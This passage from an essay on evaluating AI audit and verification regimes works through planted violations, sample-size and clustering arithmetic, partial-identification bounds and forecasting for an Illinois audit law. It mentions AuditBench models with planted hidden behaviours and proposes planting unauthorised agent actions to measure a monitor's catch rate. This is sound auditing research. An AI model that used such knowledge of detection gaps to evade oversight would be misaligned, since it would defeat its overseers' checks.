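Some models may also lack the fault that was planted in them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the AuditBench models before using them to test a new auditing method. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. Only seven passed. If an auditor had flagged six of the 13, all among those seven, its detection rate would appear to be 46%, but its rate on the models that really had the fault would be 86%. The new method worked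 on all seven, although that result is still compatible with a true success rate as low as 59%.

Investigators of AI incidents could also use planted misbehaviour. Mother Jones reports that the outside researchers who examined OpenAI's Hugging Face breach had six days on site and delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human's. A trusted third party could have added invented misbehaviour to the logs and counted how much of it the agents found. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's stated safety claims. If a developer claims that a monitor catches 95% of unauthorised actions, evaluators could test this by planting such actions and measuring the share it catches.

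Someone other than the inspectors must know which violations are planted, so that nobody punishes a company for a test and no planted fault reaches a product. The inspectors themselves must not know. Designers can also plant only the kinds of violations they have thought of.

### How many inspections a test needs

Measuring the effect of verification takes far more inspections than measuring detection. Suppose violations occur in 20% of audits without a new regime and 10% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of audits needed in each group is

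n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 20%, p₂ is 10% and p̄ is their average, 15%. The answer is about 199 audits per group, or 398 in all. If auditors catch only half of violations, the recorded rates are 10% and 5%, and the number rises to about 435 per group.

There are far fewer than 398 frontier AI developers. Suppose a lottery assigned three of six developers to audits, and all three then behaved better than all three of the others. There are 20 ways to choose three companies from six, so even if audits had no effect, the lottery would produce this result one time in 20. With eight developers split into two groups of four, the chance falls to one in 70, but audits would need a very large and consistent effect to make that result likely.

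A regulator therefore has to assign sites, training runs or periods of time to different levels of inspection. These units are more numerous, but audits of the same company are not independent, because its sites share managers, software and attitudes. When the lottery assigns whole companies, statisticians allow for this with

effective number of audits = total audits ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the number of audits per company and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Ten companies with 40 audits each provide 400 audits. If ρ is only 0.1, they are worth about 82 independent ones, far short of the 398 needed.

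Assigning audits within each company removes much of this penalty. If half of a company's training runs get frequent audits and half do not, the company's general attitude to safety affects both halves alike and drops out of the comparison. But a team that expects an audit may improve procedures that other teams also use, which hides part of the effect. It may also move its careless work to an unaudited run, which exaggerates the effect.

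Illinois could use this approach without exempting any developer. The act lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, from securing unreleased model weights to managing risks from internal use. For each developer, a lottery could choose five subjects for the auditor to examine in depth in the first year, leaving the other five for the second. Ten developers would then provide 100 comparisons instead of ten. Adding subjects could not show how an eleventh developer would behave, because the results would still describe only those ten.

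Time periods can also serve as units, with a lottery deciding which months have intensive inspection. This works for habits that change quickly, such as logging, but poorly for lasting changes, because a company that installs a security system in an inspected month still has it the next month.

Whatever the unit, the test should count breaches that happen often, such as a missing approval or an agent acting outside its permissions. Counting them is useful only if they are related to serious breaches, and a regulator can check that as incidents accumulate.

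### What the data show without an experiment

Without randomisation, an analyst can still work out the largest and smallest effects that the data allow. This approach comes from Manski's *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1990). In the invented population, the analyst sees only that the 60 joiners comply at 90% under verification and the 40 non-joiners comply at 40% without it. The joiners' rate without verification and the non-joiners' rate under it could each be anything from 0% to 100%.

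If everyone were verified, average compliance would lie between 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 0% = 54% and 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 100% = 94%. If nobody were, it would lie between 0.6 × 0% + 0.4 × 40% = 16% and 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 40% = 76%. The average effect of verification is therefore between 54 − 76 = −22 and 94 − 16 = +78 points. Without any data, the analyst could have said only that it lay between −100 and +100 points. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) shows that the width of the interval after seeing the data always equals the full range of the outcome, here 100 points, and warns that such bounds often include zero.

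Further assumptions narrow the range. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) advises researchers to report what each assumption contributes, as the table does for this population.

| Assumption | Average effect of verifying everyone |
|---|---|
| None | −22 to +78 points |
| Verification never lowers anyone's compliance | 0 to +78 points |
| Joiners are at least as compliant as non-joiners, with or without verification | −22 to +50 points |
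| Both | 0 to +50 points |

*Concave-monotone treatment response and monotone treatment selection* (Okumura and Usui, 2014) credits the combination of the two assumptions to Manski and Pepper. Under these assumptions, the largest possible effect is 50 points, which is the raw gap between members and non-members that misled the analyst at the start. The true effect of 13 points lies well inside the range.

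Either assumption could be false. Verification can lower compliance if staff stop looking for problems because they expect auditors to find them. Joiners may be less compliant than non-joiners if a regime covers companies because they have had accidents. An analyst who suspects that either assumption is false should go back to the wider range.

A small experiment helps more than another assumption. Suppose a lottery among the 60 joiners shows that they would comply at 85% without verification. We then know that compliance with no regime would be 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 40% = 67%. With both assumptions, compliance under universal verification lies between 70% and 90%, so the average effect is between 3 and 23 points. All the remaining uncertainty is about how non-joiners would comply under verification, because the experiment did not include them.

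*Instrumental Variables* (2014) recommends publishing both the effect on the group the study could reach and the bounds on the effect for everyone. Two studies can have identical bounds even if only one found a clear effect in any group. *Partial Identification of Treatment Effects for Generalizability* (2016) applies the same method to studies in which the participating schools are not a random sample of all schools.

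### Reading a clean record

Inspectors who find nothing have still learned something about whether a company is violating a rule, even though they have not learned why it complies. How much they have learned depends on the detection probability. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company is running a forbidden project, and each inspection would find the project 30% of the time. The chance that five inspections all miss it is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The chance that the company is violating the rule after five clean inspections is then

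(0.20 × 0.17) ÷ (0.20 × 0.17 + 0.80) ≈ 4%

This assumes that each inspection is an independent chance to find the project. But suppose inspectors' methods cannot detect half of all violations, for instance because they occur at an unlisted site, and each inspection finds the other half 60% of the time. A single inspection still has a 30% chance of finding a violation, so the chance that a violation goes undetected is the same in both cases after one inspection, but diverges with each further clean inspection.

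| Clean inspections | Chance of a violation if inspectors can find every kind | Chance of a violation if half are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 11% | 13% |
| 5 | 4% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 11% |

More inspections of the same kind cannot push the chance in the last column below 11%, but a different method, such as interviewing staff, can. If interviews would reveal half of the otherwise invisible violations, and investigators hear of none when they interview staff after the five clean inspections, the chance falls from 11% to 6%. Planted violations can distinguish the two cases only if some are of a kind that inspectors may be unable to see.

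If the company could have stopped the project before the inspectors came and restarted it later, five clean visits are much weaker evidence of compliance than they appear to be in the table.

### Two questions that forecasters confuse

A forecaster may want to know whether the parties that adopt a regime will comply, or what imposing the regime on everyone would change. Past adopters' compliance is a fair guide to future adopters' compliance, as long as both groups join for similar reasons and face similar rules. In the invented population, the compliance forecast for volunteers would be 90%.

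Past adopters are a poor guide to the effect of making verification mandatory. If everyone had to accept verification, overall compliance would rise from 67% to 80%. A forecaster who applied the volunteers' compliance rate to everyone would predict 90%. One who measured the 5-point effect on volunteers and added it to 67% would predict 72%.

Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, measured this kind of error in a programme that mails American households reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. Opower, the company behind it, had run 111 randomised trials with 8.6 million households. Allcott used detailed data from the first ten trials to predict the average effect at the next 101 sites, adjusting for differences between the households. The predictions were too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points, which is large compared with the savings of about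 2% that the press credited to the programme.

None of those trials had selection between households, but their sites were not a random sample of places. Utilities in environmentalist areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded more. Utilities also started with the households that used the most energy, which had more to cut. In medicine, two large trials of an operation to clear the arteries in the neck similarly accepted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. Use of the operation then nearly doubled, and a later study found significantly higher death rates at hospitals that had not taken part in the trials.

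Early adopters of AI audits may have the staff and the willingness to act on what auditors find, in which case early results will be too optimistic about later adopters. Or they may already have good safeguards, so that auditors can add little and a careless developer would improve more. Allcott allows for both possibilities in general, but nobody has yet measured which applies to AI developers.

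If governments adopt a verification regime, that is evidence about what they already wanted. Suppose a forecaster estimates how many forbidden training runs there would be if the United States and China signed a verified limit. In most scenarios where they sign, both governments have already become less eager to train such models. Even if the forecast is right, subtracting it from today's number of runs would not give the agreement's effect, because some of the drop could have happened without it.

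### Steps in a real forecast

The audits in Illinois can serve as an example, because the law already exists and covers developers whether or not they volunteer.

1. **State an event that a stranger could check.** "Developers will comply with SB 315" is too vague. "At least one developer's first audit report will describe a material deviation" is better, since the act requires auditors to describe such deviations and developers to publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.
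2. **Separate compliance from effect.** The event above concerns recorded compliance. A question about the effect of audits cannot be settled by watching the audited companies, so it should refer to a comparison that somebody plans to make, such as subjects audited in the first year against those left until the second.
3. **Estimate what developers would do without audits.** Their conduct before Illinois proposed the law is the best starting point, and conduct in 2027 may already reflect preparation.
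4. **Choose reference classes with the same kind of entry.** Californian employers picked at random for safety inspections are closer to this case than companies that signed the White House commitments. A forecaster should use several classes and adjust each for how heavily the authorities punish violations.
5. **Allow for depth.** Developers write their own frameworks, so some may promise only what they already do. That would reduce deviations and the effect of audits together.
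6. **Turn violations into recorded violations.** This requires a detection probability, with a wide range until someone has tested the auditors.
7. **Publish a range and the reasons for it**, and compare it with the outcome later.

The table works through an invented case with ten developers, each of which acts independently.

| Scenario | Chance that a developer deviates | Chance that the auditor reports it | Chance of at least one report |
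|---|---|---|---|
| Audits change nothing | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| Audits reduce deviations by a third | 20% | 50% | 65% |
| Audits reduce deviations by a third, and auditors are more thorough | 20% | 80% | 83% |

A forecaster who considers the three scenarios equally likely should put the chance of at least one reported deviation at 76%. That forecast is reasonably informative about the record but almost useless for judging the law. If the first round of audits produced no reports of deviations, the probability that audits reduce deviations should rise only from 67% to 73%. If tests with planted violations had first ruled out the more thorough auditors, the same result would raise that probability from 50% to 64%.
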